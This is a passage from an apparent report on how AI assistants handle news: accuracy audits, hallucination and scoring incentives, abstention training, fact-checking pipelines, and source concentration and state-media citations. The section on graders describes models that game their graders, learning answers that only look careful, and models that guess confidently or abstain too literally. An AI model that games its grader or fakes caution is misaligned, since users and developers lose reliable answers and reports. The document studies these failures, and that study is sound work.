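None of these studies grades reporters' work by the same rules. The EBU accepts that all media organisations occasionally make the kinds of errors it looked for, but gives no rate for them. The broadcasters could have measured one without much difficulty by mixing in some answers by their own staff, since the graders did not know which assistant had written each answer.

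Sourcing would be hard to compare between assistants and newspapers. Printed newspaper stories have no links, so almost all of them would fail under the rule that counted against Gemini. The British papers that Lewis and colleagues studied rarely credited even the news agencies whose copy they used.

Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and journalism researchers have measured it for decades by sending published stories to the people who appear in them. In a 2005 American study, Scott Maier of the University of Oregon surveyed 4,800 people who had been sources for stories in 14 newspapers. They found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories. That figure isn't directly comparable to the EBU's 20%, because Maier's respondents reported anything they thought was wrong, however small, and knew details that an outside grader would miss. It is more comparable to the 81% of answers with an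 issue of any kind, though that figure also covers sourcing and context.

The useful comparison for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot is with what they would do otherwise, and only NPR's test made that comparison. Absolute accuracy still matters for people who don't compare. In BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

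| Test | Compared with | Result | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EBU, May–June 2025 | Journalists' standards for a good answer | 45% had a significant issue, 20% on accuracy | Free assistants were unreliable on news in mid-2025 |
| BBC's two rounds, 2024–25 | The same four products six months earlier | Significant issues fell from 51% to 37% | The products were improving, at least on BBC questions |
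| Huo, July 2026 | The first page of search results | Complete failures: 12 of 180 for chatbots, 18 of 120 for search | On known propaganda, a chatbot was at least as safe as a search |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Nothing | More than 28% repeated the false claim | Chatbots can be led into repeating falsehoods |
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | The summary's own cited pages | 11.0% of claims unsupported, perhaps 5.3% | A link does not guarantee support |
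| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Cited pages and physicians' lists | 56.7% of cited statements supported; no relation to accuracy | Good citations are a poor sign of a good medical answer |
| Maier, 2005 | The recollection of people in the story | Errors in 61% of newspaper stories | Newspapers make many mistakes too, on a different measure |

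## Whether verification can be trained into a model

The tests described so far measured assistants as their developers had trained them, but developers can change the training. People who want assistants to verify claims expect that they can learn to check what they read, as a new reporter does. Those who would leave verification to newsrooms doubt that an assistant will ever do much more than pass on other people's checks.

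Checking claims is a habit separate from knowing a lot. A reporter new to a town can check every name in a story, while a veteran may trust her memory and get one wrong. Language models can also be knowledgeable and careless. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second among current models for factual knowledge. But of the questions the model failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to 59%, when it could have said that it didn't know.

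### Why guessing pays

Part of the problem starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge number of documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, begins with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. When the researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

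The proof shows that writing only true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from plausible false ones. Given a set of statements that is half true and half false, a model that wrote only true statements could sort them, because it would give the true ones a higher probability. If nothing in the training data separates a real birthday from an invented one, no model can sort those statements reliably, so a model that writes them will sometimes write false ones. The rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate of sorting mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A lot of local news consists of facts that may appear in only one article, such as the name of the engineer who inspected a bridge.

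A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and later training could teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly doesn't, because developers compare models on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On such a test, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits what it doesn't know, because even a 5% chance of being right is better than none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way. The tenth gave some credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a fair answer with invented details.

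They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 30% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points if it answers, so it should abstain and score zero. The table shows the expected score for answering at other thresholds.

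| Chance of being right | Ordinary marking (*t* = 0) | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The penalty also gives a model more reason to search. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer and a search would make it 95% sure. Under ordinary marking, the search adds 0.35 points. With *t* = 0.75, the model would abstain without the search, so searching adds 0.80. A search tool alone is not enough, because under ordinary marking a model still scores better by guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

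Somebody has to choose the confidence threshold. An assistant could reasonably report a football score when it is 80% sure, but it should be much surer before calling a named builder a fraudster. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but think this is impractical because the harm varies with the question and the user. They prefer an explicit, somewhat arbitrary threshold to an unstated one.

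The paper explains why models guess, but it does not show that its rule fixes the problem, because no model was trained with it. The rule also needs a marker who knows the right answer, and there isn't one for an hour-old rumour.

### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in business, law, health, software and other fields. Its main score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals, which is the rule above with *t* = 0.5. The test also has a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or only partly answered.

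| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B, a very small model | 8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 59% |

The 57% figure for Claude comes from its other scores. It got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong, which is 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. Because the scores are rounded, the true rate could be a few points higher or lower.

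These differences are very large for products that compete for the same users. They don't by themselves show which model to trust, since a model can get a low rate by declining almost everything. Out of 1,000 questions, Claude would get about 790 right and 120 wrong. A more cautious model might get 600 right and guess wrongly on 4% of the other 400, which is 16 wrong answers. The test deducts one point for each wrong answer, so Claude would win by 670 to 584. If it deducted 3 points, the cautious model would win by 552 to 430. The two would tie at a deduction of about 1.8 points, and most editors would probably penalize a false news report more than that.

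Companies can reduce guessing quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. The test used an older set of questions, so the 51% can't be compared with the figures in the table. OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so we can't tell which change caused the drop. But a model can evidently guess less without losing knowledge.

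Leaderboards have started to reward models for avoiding wrong answers. In the October version of Artificial Analysis's overall index (2026), accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding wrong answers for another 5%. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits that model's high ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues wanted changes like this in the main rankings because companies can easily ignore a separate test of hallucination.

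An assistant can also say that it isn't sure of its answer, but at present its wording is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still often have been misled. *Wrong with Confidence* also tested questions that left out who or what they were about, such as whether the water is safe, without naming the town. The models mostly picked a meaning and answered. Of 471 such answers, only 27 stated the assumption or pointed out that something was missing.

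### Using whatever is supplied

Abstaining is only part of verification. A reporter also has to doubt information from other people, and models seem to be worse at this than at noticing that information is missing.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, took school arithmetic problems that lacked a fact needed for the answer and added a made-up premise to each. Some premises were useless. When the model was told that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, it answered that there was no financial information in the problem. Other premises were just as unsupported but supplied a number. When it was told that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model multiplied by 14 and answered $42, without mentioning that the price appeared nowhere in the problem.

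Madiraju tested four open models, with about 2 billion to 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 150 problems in each condition. When the made-up premise was usable, the models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say that the question couldn't be answered and 9 to 37 points more likely to answer it. The largest models flagged more problems, but the gap remained at every size.

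Answering $42 is reasonable if the user is entitled to set the terms of the problem, and nobody had told the models to reject the question's premises. Madiraju accepts this, and the paper shows what models do by default rather than what they could do if asked. The source didn't support the premises, but nobody had shown them to be false. Two further results are harder to excuse. In a reading test, models sometimes wrote "The passage states" before a made-up figure. When Madiraju altered one number partway through a worked solution, the smallest model noticed only 34% of the time, although it could have checked that number against the problem.

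Barnoy and Reich found something similar among Israeli reporters, who relied on a source until they had a reason to doubt it. The habit is riskier in an assistant because a search is likely to return something it can use. The missing number can come from a press release or, in a data void, from a propaganda site. A model that would have said "I can't find this" without searching can then repeat that number.

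### Soft corrections

Even a model that can recognise a false claim may not correct it clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tests seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,685 false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, made from wrong answers in exam questions. The simulated user either asks directly whether a statement is true or mentions it in passing, as a student who wants search terms for an exam or a professor looking for papers.

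Most of the models objected less often when the statement came up in passing than when they had to judge it directly. Of the replies to the students and professors, 65.3% contained some objection, but 29.4% mixed objection with agreement, usually with the agreement first. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two in 60.1% of its replies. Models also objected less to a false statement when the user said it came from a textbook than when it came from a friend. This is a sensible starting point because a textbook is normally the better source, but the models apparently trusted a label that anyone can attach. The forgers who put *Le Point*'s name on their video relied on the same kind of trust.

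The replies averaged nearly 47 lines, with the objection in two or three of them. The researchers then showed replies to 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese and asked them to rate each false statement before and after reading. For English and German speakers, only an outright refutation reliably made the ratings more accurate. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time after a refutation, compared with 28.7% after a hinted objection. The only replies that clearly helped Chinese speakers were ones that agreed first and then objected indirectly, so a company can't solve this by training one blunt style into every language.

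All the participants were choosing search terms, which distracted them from whether the claims were true. The result is therefore more discouraging than it would be for people who ask "is this true", but it is probably realistic for people who pick up false claims while looking for something else.

Starting the model's reply with the phrase "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue from there made models object more often. In English, some objected as often as they did when asked directly. However, the models also objected to some true statements. Models from the Qwen family, which objected most consistently to begin with, already wrote "wait" in over 95% of their reasoning, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the models already had some of the ability and needed a prompt to use it, which is encouraging for efforts to train the habit.

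### Training a model to abstain or to cite

Researchers have trained models to abstain in two main ways. *R-Tuning* (2024), by Hanning Zhang and colleagues, asks a model a set of questions to find out which it gets right, adds "I am sure" to the answers it knew and "I am unsure" to the rest, then trains the model on the result. The models got better at abstaining on questions they couldn't answer, including kinds of questions that were not in the training.

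*TruthRL*, by Zhepei Wei and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This scoring cut hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The result is direct evidence for the kind of scoring Kalai and colleagues recommend, although the tests used questions with settled answers.

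Developers can also reward a model for supporting its claims. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to back each answer with a quotation from a web page, using people's ratings of whether the quotation supported the answer. Raters judged 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions to be good and properly supported, and 90% when the model declined the third of questions it was least confident about. This trains grounding, but a supported claim may still be false, as DeepMind's researchers pointed out. To train corroboration, a developer would have to reward the model for finding a second source that did not copy the first, which none of these experiments did.

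### Adding a second check

An AI company could leave the model unchanged and have it or another model check each answer in a separate step. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of this on 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. The system could not search. For each claim, it got a packet of short passages, which mixed evidence people had collected for that claim with passages written for other claims. It then had to choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough information.

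| Procedure | Claims right, out of 300 |
| --- | --- |
| One model with 9 billion parameters | 186 |
| One model with 27 billion parameters, same family | 156 |
| The 9-billion model asked five times, majority verdict | 196 |
| A "Tribunal" of several roles, alone | 153 to 164 |
| The 9-billion model, overruled when the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 |

In the Tribunal, two roles put forward quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the packet. An auditor then reads the quotation without knowing which side it was meant to help, and the program works out the verdict from the findings that survive. The process fairly closely resembles an editor questioning a reporter. On its own, it did worse than one small model, mainly because it declined to decide on almost half of the claims. When used only to overrule the small model, it did about as well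 as asking that model five times, at a similar cost. It also replaced seven correct verdicts with wrong ones.

These gains are small. Shuffling the order of the passages changed whether the verdict was right on 8% of claims, and the five-fold vote added about three points. Pavlíček and colleagues also review earlier studies in which models revised their own answers without new information and changed right answers to wrong ones at least as often as the reverse. Caulfield's "second whack" probably helps for a different reason, since he tells the chatbot to go back to the sources, where it may find something new.

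Using a model from another company did not provide an independent opinion either. Pavlíček and colleagues compared the 27-billion-parameter model, which is from the Qwen family, with Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Both were wrong on 124 of the same claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of those. If an assistant reports that three AI systems agreed on a claim, a reader should treat that as weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

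The experiment also tested whether the models would abstain when the evidence was removed and only passages about other claims remained. The 9-billion-parameter model still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27-billion-parameter model on 21. In one case the Tribunal refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine and the auditor agreed with it, but the procedure had no way to detect that it was about something else.

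All the models were small, ran in compressed form and had step-by-step reasoning turned off. The instructions came from earlier work with the 9-billion-parameter model, which may have put the larger one at a disadvantage. The results are weak evidence about the best assistants of late 2026, but they better support the conclusion that an extra step adds little when it brings no new evidence.

### Written instructions

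Written behaviour rules are the cheapest method, and the companies already publish theirs. The experiments suggest that a model may follow a rule badly or too well.

Madiraju told the smallest of the four models to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before replying. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This test used one prompt on one small model, and a larger model might well have handled it better.

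The 27-billion-parameter model in the fact-checking study had the opposite problem. It answered "not enough information" on 59 of the 105 supported claims. One of the claims it answered this way was that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence packet described the crime and the sentence but didn't repeat the names. The smaller model labeled the claim supported, as the professional fact-checkers had. The larger model's answer followed its instructions literally, since they required evidence for the whole claim.

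The Tribunal abstained on the claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, although all three figures in its packet were between 8% and 11%. The quotations and the auditor's assessment both supported refuting the claim, but the program compared numbers only if the claim itself named the period. A human editor would have waived that rule. Newsroom rules of this kind work because the people who apply them know their purpose. A developer has to train that understanding into the model because it won't fit in the instructions.

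### Looking careful to the grader

All the training methods depend on a grader, either a person or another model, to decide which answers to reward. The model learns to produce whatever the grader rewards, which can include answers that only look careful.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that people who rate answers often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Developers train a reward model to predict those ratings and then train the assistant to score well on it, so the assistant learns to sound sure. If developers correct for this by rewarding caveats, the assistant can learn to add them everywhere, and readers can no longer use them to tell which claims are uncertain. Similarly, Agnoli and colleagues' results suggest that a grader that counts links will get more links, but not necessarily more accurate answers.

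A developer can use a model to grade millions of answers, but the model may not detect a missing check. Madiraju asked models to judge worked solutions from which a necessary step had been deleted. The models passed between 78% and 99% of these solutions. The largest model flagged 29.3% of the solutions that contained an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a missing step. The models' task was to judge whether the answer followed, and a reader can sometimes fill in a missing step, so passing some of these solutions was fair. But if a developer used a grader like the largest model to reward verification, an assistant that skipped a check would lose marks only about one time in twenty.

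Some users already suspect that this has happened. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of the model's work in general, not of its answers about news specifically.

The best defence is to reward things that the model can't fake in its prose. The system's log shows whether it opened a page before citing it, and a program can compare a quotation with the original. A model could still learn to open pages and ignore them, so a developer can also grade some answers later on what turned out to be true. For breaking news, the same delayed grading could also test calibration, with the assistant rewarded for claims that held up and for uncertainty that proved justified. This would be slow and expensive,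 but it would come closer to teaching verification than anything in the experiments above.

### What training cannot supply

The newsroom norms that can be checked mechanically look trainable now. These include opening the original, quoting it exactly, naming the right speaker and noticing that a page is from 2006. A developer can check millions of examples cheaply, without relying on a grader's impression. Admitting uncertainty also looks trainable, given the results on abstention and how quickly OpenAI cut its guessing rate, though a model can overdo it, as the bacon case shows.

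Corroboration is harder to train because the grader has to know where a story began, and the models in Madiraju's tests tended to use whatever they were given. Still, fact-checkers have traced thousands of false stories to their origins, and a developer could train a model on those cases. It is unknown whether the skill would carry over to new forgeries, and the evidence from small models isn't reassuring.

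Seeking the accused party's answer is different because it depends on what that party can expect. Training can get an agent to write a polite email to a ministry, but the ministry will want to know whether anyone will publish its reply and whom to call if the reply comes out garbled. Newspapers can give that assurance because people can hold them to it. In 1982 two Minnesota newspapers promised anonymity to a political consultant, Dan Cohen, and then printed his name. He sued, and in 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment did not protect the newspapers from his suit. He eventually kept $200,000 in damages. If a model wrote such a promise, only the company behind it could be sued for breaking it.

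The same is true of the threshold for repeating an accusation. Training can make a model apply a threshold of 90% or 99%, but somebody has to choose the number and defend it to the people it harms.

A company also has to maintain whatever checking it trains into a model, because it replaces its models every few months. In November, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to leave key facts out of answers to questions about code, even though it scored higher overall. Nobody had promised users that this would not happen. A company that wanted people to rely on its assistant's checking could publish the thresholds it trains for, test every new version against them, and hold back a release that did worse.

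## Which sources reach the reader

An AI assistant can compare only the sources its search returns, however well its developer trains it to check claims. People who want newsrooms to do the verifying fear that assistants will rely on a few large publishers, while those who want assistants to do it reply that they can read far more widely than any person. Who is right matters because a second source helps verify a claim only if its information was gathered independently.

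Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an outlet that investigates it will report it nine times in ten if it is true and one time in ten if it is false. One report raises the chance that the claim is true to 90%. If three outlets investigate separately and all report the claim, the odds that it is true are 9 × 9 × 9 to 1, so the chance that it is false is one in 730. If only one outlet investigates and the other two copy its report, that chance is still one in ten. The reader sees three links in both cases, and an assistant that treated the copies as separate investigations would underestimate the risk of error 73-fold.

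Copying is common, as the British newspapers of 2006 showed, and it can carry a government's words into outlets the government doesn't control. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* traces quotations through the Russian press. When another Russian outlet used a quotation after state-controlled media had, the state media's use was the cause in an estimated 24.2% of cases on average. For Radio Echo Moscow, an independent station, the estimate was 24.7%.

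### Ways to measure diversity

The simplest measure of source diversity is the number of outlets an assistant cites, but it doesn't show how unevenly the citations are spread among them. Researchers therefore also report the share that goes to the top few outlets, or the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition regulators use to judge mergers. The HHI is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so it reaches 10,000 when one outlet gets every citation. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized outlets that would produce the same score.

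If one outlet gets 40% of an assistant's news citations and six others get 10% each, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration is 40² + 6 × 10² = 2,200. This is as concentrated as an equal split among about 4.5 outlets, although the assistant cites seven. If the owner of the largest outlet also owns two of the others, the HHI by owner is 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000, equivalent to an equal split among 2.5 owners.

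Another common measure, the Gini index, is 0 when every cited outlet gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one outlet gets nearly all of them. It can mislead by making a system that cites more outlets look less diverse. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) reports an example from about 24,000 conversations on a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Perplexity's models cited 1,430 news outlets, and the top 20 received 28.5% of their news citations. Google's cited 881 outlets, and the top 20 received 31.9%. Perplexity looks more diverse on both counts, but its Gini index was higher (0.77 against 0.69) because it cited so many outlets only once or twice.

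Researchers can also measure how citations are spread across countries, languages, outlet sizes and political leanings, but this requires classifying the outlets. Yang classified political leaning with the same Twitter-based measure of audiences that DeVerna and colleagues used. Right-leaning outlets received 0.3% to 1.2% of each company's news citations and left-leaning outlets 14.5% to 26.3%. Most of the rest went to centrist outlets.

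The audits described below count outlets or owners but don't trace citations back to the original report, so even a very diverse list of sources could come from one press release.

### A few large publishers

In October and November 2025 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions written by another AI model to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the *Guardian* as a source in 58% of its answers, the *Telegraph* in 4%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. The BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet, did not appear in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers, but AI Overviews used it for 52.5% of the questions that produced a summary.

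Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that one outlet got, on average, 34% of each tool's citations of journalism. That share alone adds 34² = 1,156 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen (2026) compared the four tools with how British people reached news in 2017. He reports that all four were far more concentrated than search, social media, news aggregators, television, print or visits to news sites. He cautions that the comparison is not like for like, since most of the 2017 figures came from tracking real people and the new ones from test questions.

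A much larger comparison found a smaller gap. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares estimated visits to news sites in 77 countries with how often five AI systems cited those sites. In the median country, the HHI, a measure of concentration, was higher for citations than for visits by a factor of 1.23 for Grok, 1.35 for ChatGPT, 1.57 for AI Overviews, 1.60 for Copilot and 2.08 for Gemini. Grouping outlets by owner reduced these ratios to between 1.11 and 1.79. Some of this concentration may be unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few sources.

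The outlet that the AI systems cited most was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The systems also ranked a country's outlets more similarly than popularity alone would explain, with a median correlation between their rankings of 0.65 where Carragher expected about 0.26. Yet Yang found that models from different companies often cited quite different news sites. The assistants probably agree roughly on which outlets matter in a country but differ in which they favour, as they did with the *Guardian* and the BBC in IPPR's test.

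Carragher also estimated that concentration of the American news audience would rise by 33.3% if all searches in the country went through AI Overviews and readers visited sites in proportion to the citations. On the same measure, Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner in October 2026, raised concentration by 9.9%. Readers seldom follow citations, so the scenario shows the size of the gap and isn't a forecast.

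Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney collected 434 news summaries that Copilot wrote for a user in Australia. Only about a fifth linked to any Australian outlet, and for three of the seven prompts none did, according to the University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026). When Copilot used Australian sources, they were mostly a few dominant ones. The summaries rarely mentioned the country's regions.

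The prompts explain part of this result. Koskie used the ones Copilot recommended, such as a request for the top global news stories, and American sources are a reasonable choice for that. Somebody who asked about a council in rural Queensland might have got different sources. But Copilot's suggestions shape what people ask, so suggestions that include no local questions already exclude local news. The study is also older than its publication date suggests, because Koskie did the research in 2024, according to Birmingham (2026) in *AI platforms favour global media over Australian outlets, Sydney Uni study finds*.

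### Who has a deal and who blocks the crawler

The *Guardian* has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, while the BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet, tries to keep AI companies' crawlers off its site. OpenAI told City AM that it respects the choice of publishers like the BBC (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*). So the BBC is absent from ChatGPT because of a dispute over rights, not a judgement about its reliability.

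Yang's data suggest that agreements generally affect which publishers AI systems cite. The 20 news sites that OpenAI's models cited most included the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, *Axios*, *Time*, *El País*, *As*, *The Atlantic* and *Le Monde*, which all belong to companies that had signed agreements with OpenAI. These eight sites got 37% of the models' news citations. Of the eight, only the Associated Press was also in the top 20 for Google and Perplexity, with 2.0% and 0.9%. Yang did not test the effect of agreements, and OpenAI may have sought out publishers that its models would have cited anyway.

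Agreements between publishers and AI companies don't fully explain which sources are cited. Gemini also cited the *Guardian* more than any other outlet, although the *Guardian*'s deal is with OpenAI, and Perplexity cited the BBC most even though the BBC blocks its crawler. According to Axel Bruns's blog notes on Koskie's talk (snurb.info, 2025), Koskie saw signs that Copilot promoted outlets with a commercial relationship to Microsoft, but a study of the sources alone can't show why Copilot cited them.

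Small outlets have the least to offer in negotiations with AI companies. *The future of news*, a House of Lords committee report, warns that outlets without deals may struggle to reach readers through AI search. Fact-checkers face the same risk, since few of them have deals. Britain's new opt-out from Google's AI features may leave more gaps like the BBC's.

Blocking does not necessarily keep a publisher's reporting out of an answer. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC stories. Claude never cited the BBC but got 90.4% right, and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers but got 85.0% right. Other outlets may have reported the same events independently or repeated the BBC's story. Readers can't tell which from the links, so they don't know how many independent sources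 there are.

Many AI answers don't name the outlet in their text. In a Canadian test of 140 articles, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI News Audit* found that 52% of answers linked to a Canadian website but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

### The same question in another language

The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested got 79% of the Hindi questions right, compared with 89% to 91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. They wrote Hindi fluently but often failed to find the Hindi reporting. The site they cited most for Hindi questions was the English Wikipedia. One BBC Hindi story said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but the chatbots answered from English maritime sources, which gave 10% to 12%. Part of the accuracy gap arose because the BBC's Hindi service covers more local stories, which were harder in every language.

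Plenty of information is available in Mandarin, but the Chinese government controls much of it. For *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin on ten false claims that favoured China. It asked each chatbot about each claim twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true, which produced 220 answers in each language.

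| Share of answers | English | Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the false claim | 24% | 33% |
| Repeated it, claims about Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| Repeated it, claims about the West | 15% | 25% |
| Used a stock phrase of Chinese propaganda | 7% | 18% |

One question concerned the petition against Taiwan's president that Caulfield had asked ChatGPT about. The French company Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence for the petition when asked in English, but confirmed it when asked in Mandarin, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

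The nine-point gap between Mandarin and English is based on only ten claims. The audit's Mandarin figures for its two topics average about 32%, slightly below its overall figure of 33%. Eight of the chatbots did worse in Mandarin, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The choice of chatbot mattered more than the language: across both languages, ChatGPT repeated 13% of the claims, while China's DeepSeek repeated 40%. The audit used some old models, including Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0.

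State media can affect an AI system's answers through the text its model learns from, as well as through search results. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found that models took a more pro-government tone in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, but the paper also presents more direct evidence from China. According to NewsGuard's summary, almost a quarter of the material about Chinese leaders and institutions in one widely used training dataset overlapped substantially with state-coordinated phrasing.

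The audits in the *Nature* study date from 2023 and 2024. One of its researchers, Messing, has since tested newer models by giving them half of a state-media phrase to complete. They supplied the other half considerably more often than the older models did, so they have memorised more of this material. A model can memorise a slogan without endorsing it, and might even be better at spotting slogans it has memorised. A company that removed Xinhua from its search results would still have Xinhua's phrases in its training data.

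### State media among the citations

Estimates of how often assistants cite state media depend on which outlets count as state media. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan in late 2025. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of the answers. Its list of state-aligned outlets includes Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government mostly funds and which the chatbots cited 52% of the time. Yang used quality ratings that class Al Jazeera as a high-quality source. The 57% figure would probably be far lower if FDD had excluded Al Jazeera.

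The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, used a narrower definition. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that the institute's researchers asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine and found sources linked to the Russian state in 18% of 300 answers. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for slanted ones and 24% for requests for material to support a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

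Language made little difference there, but the test covered only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and the Russian state dominates the web in none of them. That may be why the result seems to contradict NewsGuard's. When people in 16 countries asked in their national language, Carragher found that state-controlled outlets got 16.7% of the citations to the country's own press, compared with 6.0% when the question was in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference.

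Carragher found that, for questions in the national language, assistants cited state-controlled outlets at 1.01 times the rate their audience would predict, but commercial outlets of similar size at only 0.61 times. This fits FDD's explanation that state media are free to read and welcome crawlers, whereas many commercial publishers charge readers or block crawlers. If so, paying independent publishers for access would be part of the remedy.

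A citation count also doesn't show how a source was used. Xinhua is a good source for what the Chinese government announced but a poor one for whether millions of Taiwanese signed a petition. An assistant that wrote "Xinhua reported" would be following an ordinary newsroom rule. Mistral's assistant instead wrote "according to multiple media reports", which hid the weakness of its evidence.

### Rival assistants as rival fact-checkers

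Asmolov expects the differences between assistants to become a matter of state policy. He starts from "epistemic sovereignty", his term for the authority to decide what counts as knowledge within a political community. Governments increasingly want their own AI models, and an assistant acts as a fact-checker when it answers "is this true?" A government that controls the national assistant can therefore build its version of events into the answers. If several governments do this, citizens of different countries will get incompatible verdicts on the same claim, each from a system that appears neutral.

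Asmolov has some evidence for the early stages. Russian models such as GigaChat and YandexGPT censor answers about the war in Ukraine and Chinese politics, and Chinese models restrict discussion of Russian politics. Russia has been drafting a ban on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. China's rules already require AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes. He is more cautious about Russia's state-backed fact-checking network, because its boasts about using AI don't show that the system works.

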